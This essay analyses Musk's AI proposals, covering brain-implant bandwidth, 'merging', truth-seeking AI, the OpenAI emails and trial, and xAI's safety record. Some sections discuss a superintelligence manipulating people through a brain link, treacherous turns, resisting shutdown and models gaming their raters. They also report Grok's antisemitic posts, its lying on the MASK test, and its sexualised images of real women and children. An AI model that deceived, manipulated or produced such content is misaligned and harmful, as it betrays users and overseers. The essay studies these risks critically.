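Brain implants started out slower than that. Zheng and Meister cite one that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), people with paralysis tried to move their fingers as if typing and reached up to 22 words a minute. Implants that decode attempted speech are faster. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he has used such an implant at home for about two years, producing close to two million words at an average of 56 a minute. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, a computer reads his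 words aloud in a digital copy of his old voice.

Harrell's implant is not Neuralink's. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's own patients had typed at up to 40 words a minute, and that the company was aiming for 140 in a new speech trial. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a person with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the result came from a single participant and that Neuralink hadn't described the task.

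| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Clear narration | 160 | 13 |
| Implant, imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant, attempted typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink, speech | 75 | 6.3 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |

Neuralink usually advertises a different number, the speed at which patients move a cursor by thought. The highest in ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by fans, is 10.39 bits a second, and Tesla North gives 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse. These bits are easier to produce than the ones in the table. The user clicks on squares that light up at random, so no part of the answer is predictable. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, each correct click counts for about ten bits, so ten bits a second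 means about one correct click a second. This is a wonderful result for someone who can't move their hands, but it only matches the speed of an able-bodied person using a mouse.

Merging needs a much higher data rate. In August 2024 Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that the rate might reach a million bits a second in about five years. In the transcript he boasts that the first patient achieved "a bit per second", but he almost certainly said "eight bits", because he called it twice the world record, which was then between four and five. Getting from eight bits to a million in five years takes 17 doublings, or one every three and a half months. At that pace the record would have risen more than 25-fold by January 2026, but ElonX's best figure then was only about 30% higher.

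### Is the wire the problem?

Zheng and Meister think a faster connection between brain and computer would make little difference, because thought itself is slow. They collected measurements from most of a century, covering tasks as different as typing, playing a video game and memorising a pack of cards. People mostly processed information within a factor of about two of 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion bits a second.

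Their best evidence comes from blindfolded speedcubing, which separates thinking from moving. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible scrambles, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder did this in roughly 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second, with hardly any work for the hands. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, whereas studying should be much faster if slow fingers were the limit.

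People could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel able to think all of them at once. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain, once connected, would communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that he might as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who wasn't involved in their work, agrees in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

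The figure of 10 is rough. Their table includes 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and up to 50 for recognising objects. The estimate for speech is higher than the one for narration partly because it makes less allowance for how predictable a whole sentence is. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle sums up the same research as a limit of under 50. Angle runs Paradromics, which competes with Neuralink, and so has good reason to want a higher number. But even 50 bits a second is 20,000 times less than a megabit a second.

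Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, told Zimmer (2024) that Zheng and Meister's argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that they had left out the unconscious signals that keep a person standing or help them recover from a stumble. Counting those would give a "vastly higher bit rate". The higher rate matters for designing a robotic leg, but less for merging with AI, because these signals don't convey what a person wants an AI to do with the future.

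Jiang (2026) makes the most useful reply in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*. All these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so they leave open the possibility of a faster inner stream of unexpressed plans and meanings, though nobody has measured one. Jiang doubts that it could be thousands of times faster, and adds a problem that extra electrodes can't solve. An implant may pick up a word that someone considered and rejected, or a movement they cancelled. Sending those signals would raise the bit rate, but the person wouldn't have chosen to communicate them. People would still have to choose and confirm what they mean at their own speed.

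Better implants are still useful. Brain signals are noisy, so a device may have to record an enormous amount of data to recover a few words reliably, much as it takes good microphones to pick out one voice in a stadium. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* defends high data rates on these grounds. This is a good argument in the case of patients like Harrell, but it doesn't support the idea that healthy people have far more thoughts ready to communicate than their thumbs can type.

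One of Musk's own statistics also counts against that idea. He told Fridman that people communicate at less than one bit a second when averaged over a whole day. He confused bits with tokens in his calculation, but the answer holds up. Students whom Matthias Mehl and colleagues recorded for a 2007 study spoke about 16,000 words a day, which works out at 0.9 bits a second. The same people could easily manage ten bits a second, so the link they already have is idle most of the time. Musk even said that having to squeeze an idea into a few words makes people work out what matters, and that with a faster link they would probably just become more verbose.

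### A slow partner for a fast machine

Even if the implants worked as well as Musk hoped and greatly sped up human communication, people would still be far slower than an AI. He told Fridman that an AI able to communicate at terabits a second would find talking to a person "like talking to a tree". One second of that AI's output, at one terabit a second, would take about 3,000 years to send over a human connection of 10 bits a second. A link of one megabit a second would cut that to eleven and a half days.

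Chess has already tested this kind of partnership. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. For a few years a good human partner made a program stronger, because programs still had weaknesses that a human could see. Programs have since improved, and a person who overrules one today will usually make the move worse.

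Musk's best answer is that people would supply the purpose and the machine would do the work. He described humans to Fridman as a possible "source of will". Picking one plan out of a thousand takes only ten bits, or about a second at the speed Zheng and Meister measured. But anyone can type ten bits, so on this account nobody needs brain surgery to direct a superintelligence. If directing it took vastly more information than fingers can send, the brain probably couldn't produce that information in time either.

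Merging would be worth it if people had something important to tell the machine that they couldn't put into words, and they may well have. Jiang lists emotion, fatigue and the brain's own error signals among the things a good implant could detect. An AI that detected its owner's unease about a plan, before the owner could explain it, might make fewer mistakes from following instructions literally. Using an implant this way is a much more modest and more promising idea than becoming one mind with a superintelligence.

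### Whose goals?

An AI could understand someone's wishes perfectly and still not want to fulfil them. If it had goals of its own, it could use the same information to flatter or frighten the person, and a link that can also stimulate the brain would let it influence them more directly than by persuasion. At SXSW in March 2018, Musk had warned of a superintelligence that makes people happy by flooding their brains with dopamine. Six months later he was recommending a brain link that would make this easier. In 2024 he told Fridman that in a benign future AI might simply be "trying to make the human limbic system happy", which is hard to distinguish from the outcome he had warned about.

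Merging therefore works only if engineers have already solved the problem it was supposed to solve. If they knew how to build an AI that reliably serves the person it is attached to, it could serve that person through a screen instead. Attaching an AI to a brain without knowing how to do this is reckless.

The "sum of human will" is also hard to work out because people want incompatible things, and somebody has to decide whether a strong wish counts for more than a weak one, or whether a person with a more powerful AI gets a bigger say. Musk told Rogan that people using AI against each other was probably the main danger on the way to serious AI. Giving everyone superhuman abilities would not obviously reduce that danger. The monopoly he complained about to Axios would also remain if one company made the implants and controlled their software. Competition from firms like Paradromics would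 help with that, as it does with phones.

### Too late by Musk's own dates

Musk told Axios in 2018 that symbiosis was "probably on the order of a decade" away, or in about 2028. In July 2020 he expected AI vastly smarter than humans within five years, which would put it about three years ahead of symbiosis. He may have become more optimistic about implants in the meantime, since Cuthbertson reports him saying earlier in 2020 that Neuralink could make human language obsolete in as few as five years. Both would then have arrived in about 2025, leaving no time to operate on billions of people.

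Neuralink had 21 people in its trials in January 2026, according to Reuters. ElonX reports that it had 19 users at the end of 2025, half the 38 called for in a plan the company had shown to investors. If the number of users doubled every year from 19, it would not pass a billion until 2051, twenty years after Musk now expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence.

In 2026, people already talk to AI assistants aloud, ask them for advice and let them write their letters, and a headset or glasses might bring people and assistants closer without implanted wires. A defender of merging could therefore say that surgery was never essential. But the assistant belongs to the company that trained it, which can change its behaviour overnight, and no one would expect that of a layer of their own mind.

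### An AI that wants to know

In April 2023 Musk told Tucker Carlson of Fox News that he planned to build an AI called TruthGPT. He thought an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He often contrasted Earth with Mars, which he loves but which is mostly rocks and so would interest a curious mind much less. That July he made understanding the universe the mission of his new company, xAI. He preferred this plan to programming a moral code into the machine, since somebody would have to choose the code and the machine might adopt the opposite one.

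The idea of a truth-seeking AI is cleverer than it sounds. It builds on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Since nobody knows how to write down everything people value, the AI is given a simple goal, understanding everything, that happens to make people useful. This gives it at least one reason to care whether anyone is alive, which Bostrom's hypothetical machine for calculating pi lacks.

"Truth-seeking" can, however, mean honesty, accuracy or curiosity, and these affect safety differently. An honest AI tells people what it believes. That would be very valuable, because an AI that truthfully answered "Would you resist if we switched you off?" could hardly carry out a treacherous turn. Accurate beliefs make an AI more capable, whatever its goals. Musk's claim that the machine would preserve humanity relies on curiosity, which implies neither honesty nor kindness.

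Curiosity might protect us only in the way it has protected smallpox. Doctors eradicated the disease, but scientists still find the virus interesting, so two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep frozen samples. People can find something worth studying without wanting it to flourish. Scott Alexander made a similar objection to Musk's plan in his blog post *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

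A curious machine might not need many of us either. Pollsters learn a lot about a country of 300 million from a sample of a thousand, and a superintelligence could presumably learn most of what it needed from a small fraction of eight billion people, or from simulations of them. The rest would be using land and energy that could go to telescopes and particle accelerators. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to the truth-seeking machine as much as to the pi machine, because more computers help with physics too. The comparison with Mars is too easy, because to survive, humanity has to be more interesting than anything the machine could put in its place.

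There are decent replies. A careful scientist doesn't destroy an irreplaceable specimen, because nobody knows which questions will matter later, and there is only one history of life on Earth. People in cages also behave unnaturally, so an observer who wanted to understand civilisation might leave it alone. The kind of machine I. J. Good described could do that and still have the rest of the solar system for its telescopes.

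These reasons for expecting humanity to survive don't show that people would live well. An observer that never interfered would also let a plague run its course, and might learn a lot from it. Surviving permanently as research subjects could easily count as an existential catastrophe too.

Musk's plan also assumes that engineers can make a machine curious about the truth. A model trained on ratings may instead learn to give answers its raters like. In July 2025, the day before Musk presented Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world, xAI's chatbot was attacking Jews on X and calling itself "MechaHitler", and Hetzner reports that staff had to remove the posts. Within days, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the chatbot's instructions. These faults don't show what a superintelligence would be like, but they suggest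 that a system described as truth-seeking can be far from it.

### What Musk says now

Musk has since added other values to truth-seeking. At the Grok 4 launch he still called truth-seeking the most important thing for AI safety, but he also compared AI to a child genius who will outsmart its parents and whom they should raise to be truthful, honourable and good. In November 2025 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that AI needed truth, beauty and curiosity. He argued that forcing an AI to believe false things could drive it insane, a worry he often illustrates with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after being ordered to keep a secret from them.

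In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Musk on why a machine that wants to understand the universe would look after people. Musk answered that it would be curious about where humanity goes next and so would want humanity to continue. He also said it would be foolish to expect to control something vastly smarter than us, and that people could at best try to give it the right values. This position is more realistic than his 2023 version, but it loses that version's main advantage. He had hoped that an AI's curiosity would spare him from having to define "good" and "the right values".

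Musk kept the idea of merging with AI after he took up truth-seeking AI. In his 2024 interview with Fridman, he described symbiosis as Neuralink's long-term aspiration and, a few minutes later, said he hoped AI would share his interest in the nature of the universe. His emphasis has still shifted toward truth-seeking, which is understandable because a developer can try to give an AI a goal while building it, while merging can't happen until surgeons have implanted devices in people's brains.

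The two proposals don't fit together easily either. Merging would make the AI serve human desires, while a truth-seeking AI would have its own aim, which those desires may conflict with. If someone wanted to hear that smoking is harmless, a third layer that served their desires would say so, but an AI that put the truth first would not.

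## Why did Musk build AI while warning against it?

Musk couldn't try either of these ideas without building something, since somebody has to make the implants or choose what the machine is curious about. He may therefore have spent so much money on AI, despite fearing it, because he wanted to steer it from the inside. He may also simply have wanted to beat Google and OpenAI, or have concluded that nobody could stop superintelligence and he might as well take part. His conduct at Tesla, OpenAI and xAI and the private emails that came out after he sued OpenAI give some support to each explanation.

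### Tesla's cars

Tesla's AI work relied partly on OpenAI, a non-profit that Musk co-chaired and that was supposed to benefit humanity. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asked OpenAI in early 2017 to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Andrej Karpathy, a computer vision specialist, was among the researchers who spent significant time on this, and Musk then hired him for Tesla. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, but Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* had already reported in 2023 that Tesla poached Karpathy.

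In April 2019 Tesla presented a driving computer designed by its own engineers. Together, its two chips could perform 144 trillion operations a second. Each chip worked out a plan for the car and compared it with the other's, so that one could fail without causing a crash. Musk said every new Tesla now had all the hardware it needed for full self-driving. In January 2025 he admitted that Tesla would have to replace the computer for customers who had bought its self-driving software.

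All of this was narrow AI by the standard Musk had used against Pinker, and he thought the world needed it. In October 2016 he told reporters that if their negative articles put people off autonomous cars, they were "killing people". More than 37,000 people died on American roads that year, so a technology that halved road deaths would save over 18,000 lives a year.

That is a strong reason to develop safer cars, but it doesn't show that Teslas were safer. For the third quarter of 2018, Tesla reported one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one for every 492,000 miles nationwide. But drivers mainly used Autopilot on motorways, where accidents are rarer. Suppose every car, with or without Autopilot, crashes once in three million miles on motorways and once in 300,000 miles in towns. A system used only on motorways would then look much safer than the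 average car, even if it prevented no crashes.

The argument about saving lives is also limited to driving. By early 2018 Musk had a second purpose in mind for the cars, which he discussed with colleagues but not publicly.

### Leaving OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018. In its announcement, OpenAI said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would remove "a potential future conflict". Bloomberg News' *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019) reports that a year later, on Twitter, he also cited disagreements over OpenAI's development and a "painfully large number" of engineering and manufacturing problems at his companies.

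Semafor reported that few people at OpenAI had believed the first reason. Its sources said that Musk had offered to take over and run the laboratory himself, and that when the other founders refused, he left and stopped paying a large donation he had promised. The emails support the main part of this account, though they date his bid for control to the autumn of 2017, a few months earlier than Semafor did.

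Many of the emails became public as court exhibits, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk thought this was worth a conversation. In February 2016, while urging his colleagues to pay more for talent, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Arguing for higher salaries gave him a reason to sound alarmed, but he was writing privately.

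By the summer of 2017 the founders thought AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, more than they expected to raise in donations. Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company, and they negotiated over who would run it. OpenAI (2024) says he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

His own email of 13 September is more qualified. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, of whom he would appoint four, and he called a quarter of the influence his "min comfort level". But nobody could join the board unless all but one of its existing members agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked a candidate, so he could easily have delayed giving up control.

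A week later his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with it as a non-profit. The following April, in Chris Paine's film, he publicly raised a concern similar to theirs, warning that a small group could use superintelligence to take over the world.

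### The Tesla plan

In an email on 31 January 2018, Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI's published timeline summarizes this as a claim that OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. In the email itself, Musk named two options, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested perhaps doing both.

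By the next morning, Musk had narrowed this to one option. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, had written to him overnight that OpenAI was burning cash and should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Karpathy thought AI progress depended mainly on computing power, and Google could afford far more of it. If OpenAI couldn't compete but kept publishing its research, it would only be helping Google for free. He thought building a product from scratch would take too long and distract the researchers, but Tesla already made cars with computers and an internet connection. With OpenAI's help, Tesla might have full self-driving in two or three years, sell many more vehicles and use the income to pay for AI research on Google's scale.

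Musk forwarded the message, adding that Karpathy was "exactly right". He thought Tesla was the only company with any hope of rivalling Google, though even its chances were small. The founders didn't want to join Tesla. The plan would probably have disappointed them, because Tesla still had no full self-driving to sell three years later.

Musk told Pinker on 27 February that a car was only narrow AI. Less than four weeks earlier, he had endorsed a plan to fund general AI with money from cars. By OpenAI's account, he had also told its staff at a farewell meeting on 20 February that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. Musk was right about the car, but Pinker's charge of hypocrisy was more accurate than Pinker could have known, because Musk hoped to do much more at Tesla than sell driving software.

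Musk did not drop the idea when he left. On 25 March, two weeks after he told the SXSW audience how much AI scared him, his aide Shivon Zilis reported that Karpathy was drafting an announcement with a "full-stack AI lab" angle.

By the end of 2018, Musk thought even less of OpenAI's prospects. On 26 December he wrote in an email that its chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change, was "0%. Not 1%." He said that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in one man's hands. OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but Tech Emails, which hosts the trial exhibits, shows that it was "Demis". Less than two months earlier, Musk had told Kara Swisher that he had very high regard for Hassabis. He could respect Hassabis and still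 not want him in charge of the future, but his public remark gave little idea of how strongly he felt.

Musk was right that OpenAI needed a lot of money, but wrong to doubt that it could raise it. OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped investor returns in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that summer. In September 2020 Microsoft acquired an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Musk responded that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" (CNN, 2020).

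The complaint was reasonable, but Musk's own plan to merge OpenAI with Tesla would have let Tesla capture it even more completely. Sutskever had warned him in 2017 that Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't fit OpenAI's mission. Musk had also accepted limits on openness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" (OpenAI, 2024). He could fairly answer that keeping dangerous research secret is different from selling one company the exclusive use of it.

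### What the emails can't settle

The emails are good evidence that Musk really feared DeepMind, because he expressed that fear in private for years. They are also good evidence that he wanted control, but they don't show why. He could have wanted it because he sincerely believed he would handle AGI more responsibly than Hassabis, or because he wanted power or money.

His opponents give less noble reasons. OpenAI says he told the founders he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI and to have his control pass to his children after his death. These are the recollections of people he was suing. But Musk asked OpenAI in 2019 to make clear that he had no financial interest in its for-profit arm, and OpenAI says he repeatedly declined its offers of shares. He would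 hardly have declined the shares if he had mainly wanted money from OpenAI.

OpenAI and Musk's lawyers also chose which messages to publish or highlight, and some passages are still blacked out. The record is embarrassing for both sides. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that turning the non-profit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". So Musk had some reason to distrust his partners, whatever his own aims were.

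### Musk on the witness stand

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and Musk was the first witness. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all", Fortune reports, and contrasted the *Terminator* films with *Star Trek*, his example of a good outcome.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes the rest of his argument. He said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that the safe way to build AGI was without any need to make a profit. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about the company's safety procedures, Musk answered that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. But he also acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, which by the same reasoning would make it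 unsafe too.

Savitt didn't dispute that AI was dangerous, but he spent hours suggesting that Musk was at least as interested as OpenAI in profiting from AGI, and that Musk's worries grew whenever someone else was in control. He also pointed to xAI's conduct. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", a document that describes a model's abilities and risks, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes the same kind of document, called a "model card".

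Savitt also asked whether racist or sexist training material could do harm, and brought up xAI's fight against Colorado's law on AI discrimination, according to The Verge's *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender*. Musk replied that people can read something racist without becoming racist. People can, but in December 2022 he had argued the opposite about machines, tweeting that it was "deadly" to train AI to be "woke", by which he meant to lie. If training can teach a model to lie, it can presumably also teach prejudice.

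Musk also seemed to accept that xAI had partly "distilled" Grok from OpenAI's models to catch up, according to SFist's *In OpenAI Trial Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know That AI* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than having it learn everything from scratch. OpenAI suggested that this broke its terms of service.

Savitt asked why Musk hadn't founded another nonprofit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole ..." Musk said. That explains why he was angry, but not why he chose to run xAI for profit.

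*Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers forbade both sides in the OpenAI trial to discuss the danger of AI to humanity, and told Musk's lawyers that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks. But Musk lost a fight to keep the safety record of his own company, xAI, out of the case, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

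On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations barred both of his claims, breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, so a three-year limit had run out before he sued (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

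The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or whether Musk meant what he said about safety. OpenAI had also argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival business. A ruling on that argument would have addressed his motives more directly, but the jurors didn't need to decide it.

### xAI

Musk was talking to researchers about a rival to OpenAI by the end of February 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He formed xAI on 9 March and 13 days later signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI argues that only its own models had reached GPT-4's level, so Musk was in effect asking only OpenAI to stop. This overstates the case, since the letter also applied to Google, Anthropic and everyone else. But xAI was two weeks old and had nothing to pause, and the six months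 would have helped it catch up.

At xAI's public launch that July, Musk said he would pause digital superintelligence if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. In June 2025 he gave an audience of young founders a different reason. He said he had dragged his feet over AI until he realised it would happen whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Unlike the earlier reason, this one doesn't imply that his company would make AI safer.

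Musk's earlier reason repeats the logic of a 2015 email in which Altman argued that somebody was going to build AGI and it had better not be Google. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google, and Musk later founded xAI because he distrusted OpenAI. Each new lab has added to the competition that makes it hard for any of them to slow down, so the case for founding another depends on it being much safer than the rest.

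Musk set xAI up as a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. He did publish the weights of xAI's first Grok model, the internal numbers that make a trained model work, in March 2024, so anyone who had them could run it. This fit the "democratized AI" he had called for in Paine's film.

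xAI also competed with his other companies. Hetzner (2024) describes it as so far behind OpenAI that it needed every good engineer it could get, and Tesla, with more than 200 people working on AI and self-driving, was the obvious place to find them. In 2018 the stated reason for leaving OpenAI had been to avoid a conflict like this one. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, partly in order to put data centres in orbit, so Musk's AI laboratory now belongs to a rocket company that he controls. When the subject of xAI's profits came up at the trial two months later, he could avoid elaborating because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and securities rules limited what he could say.

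### xAI's safety record

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to publish a safety framework, a plan for measuring a model's dangerous abilities and deciding when not to release it. The company produced a draft in February 2025 and published the final version in August, after missing its own May deadline. The framework covers deliberate misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control, the danger Musk had talked about most.

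xAI's test for loss of control is lenient. It uses a set of questions called MASK, which puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI considers a model acceptable for release if it lies less than half the time. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, which is within that limit. Musk calls truth-seeking the most important thing for AI safety, but a model could pass this test and still give unreliable answers about what it intended to do.

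The company also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and the card appeared the following month. Later in July, the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on safety and gave xAI a D, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, so he can't easily dismiss the grade as an attack by an enemy.

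Grok's behaviour repeatedly caused trouble. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The "MechaHitler" posts followed in July. Around the end of the year, many people on X used Grok to edit photographs of real women and some children so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted its image tools.

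These incidents matter more as evidence of how xAI works than as steps towards a chatbot that takes over the world, and none of them is an existential risk. The images were possible because xAI released a tool before it had blocked an obvious abuse, not because a clever machine had aims of its own. xAI had even advertised a "spicy" mode for sexual content. If its managers wouldn't delay a product to prevent harm that anyone could foresee, it is hard to believe they would delay one because of a danger nobody had yet seen.

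xAI has also gone on fighting California's law on disclosing training data. A district judge refused to block the law, and in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* the state urges an appeals court to uphold that decision.

### Steering, rivalry or fatalism?

Some evidence suggests that Musk's warnings were sincere. He warned about AI in 2014, before he had an AI laboratory to promote, and in 2015 he paid for safety research that he didn't control. He sounds as worried in his private emails as in his speeches. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have cost xAI money.

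In practice, though, he usually wanted someone he trusted to be in charge, most often himself. At the trial he said of Tesla's robots, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," according to *Everything You Missed From Elon Musk's Testimony in the OpenAI Trial*. In January 2024 he had written that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, the same share of influence he had called his minimum at OpenAI in 2017. A quarter of the votes would give him influence without complete control, which is some evidence that he didn't simply want to rule. But he added that he would otherwise prefer to build such products outside Tesla, which put pressure on its shareholders to give him the votes.

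Rivalry explains the timing of Musk's later actions better than it explains his early warnings. After ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, he complained about the company more often and then sued it. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controls OpenAI, saying he wanted to return it to open and safe research. If Altman had accepted, Musk would also have taken over xAI's main competitor. xAI separately accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case in June because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets.

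However, Musk told OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed billions of dollars a year. He was then trying to build up AI at Tesla, and someone motivated only by competition would not have given a rival such valuable advice.

Musk's own words support fatalism as an explanation. He told Joe Rogan in September 2018 that he had become more fatalistic, and his 2025 remark about participants and spectators expresses a similar feeling. But fatalism can't explain why he tried to take control of OpenAI a year before the Rogan interview. It also doesn't explain why he later hurried to build AI. xAI says it built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, and someone who only thinks that AI is inevitable has no reason to help it arrive sooner. Fatalism may have removed an objection to building AI, but Musk still needed a motive to build it.

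The explanations become easier to tell apart when safety would cost Musk something.

| Situation | If he wants to make AI safer | If he wants to win | If he is a fatalist | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety law would be costly for xAI | He supports it | He opposes it | He doesn't care much | He supported SB 1047 |
| A model is ready before its safety report | He waits | He launches | He launches | xAI launched Grok 4 |
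| A promising laboratory won't let him lead | He keeps helping it | He leaves and competes | He loses interest | He stopped funding OpenAI, according to Semafor |
| xAI is ahead and could slow down | He slows down | He presses on | He presses on | No clear test yet |

The first three results don't all support the same conclusion, and each can be explained innocently or cynically. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 whatever Musk said, so Musk may have risked less by supporting it than it seemed. Musk could have stopped funding OpenAI because he honestly thought it would fail. Sincere concern is also hard to separate from rivalry in a man who believes he is the safest person to build AI, because he would see every competitor's success as a danger. In 2023, Semafor's writer attributed the quarrel to ego and power as well as a genuine wish to make AI safe, and suggested that Musk might think only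 he could do it.

The last row would be the most informative. A company that is behind can gain from a general slowdown, so Musk's support for one is weak evidence while xAI trails its rivals. The evidence would be much stronger if xAI had the best model, found a serious fault in it, and kept it off the market while its rivals caught up.
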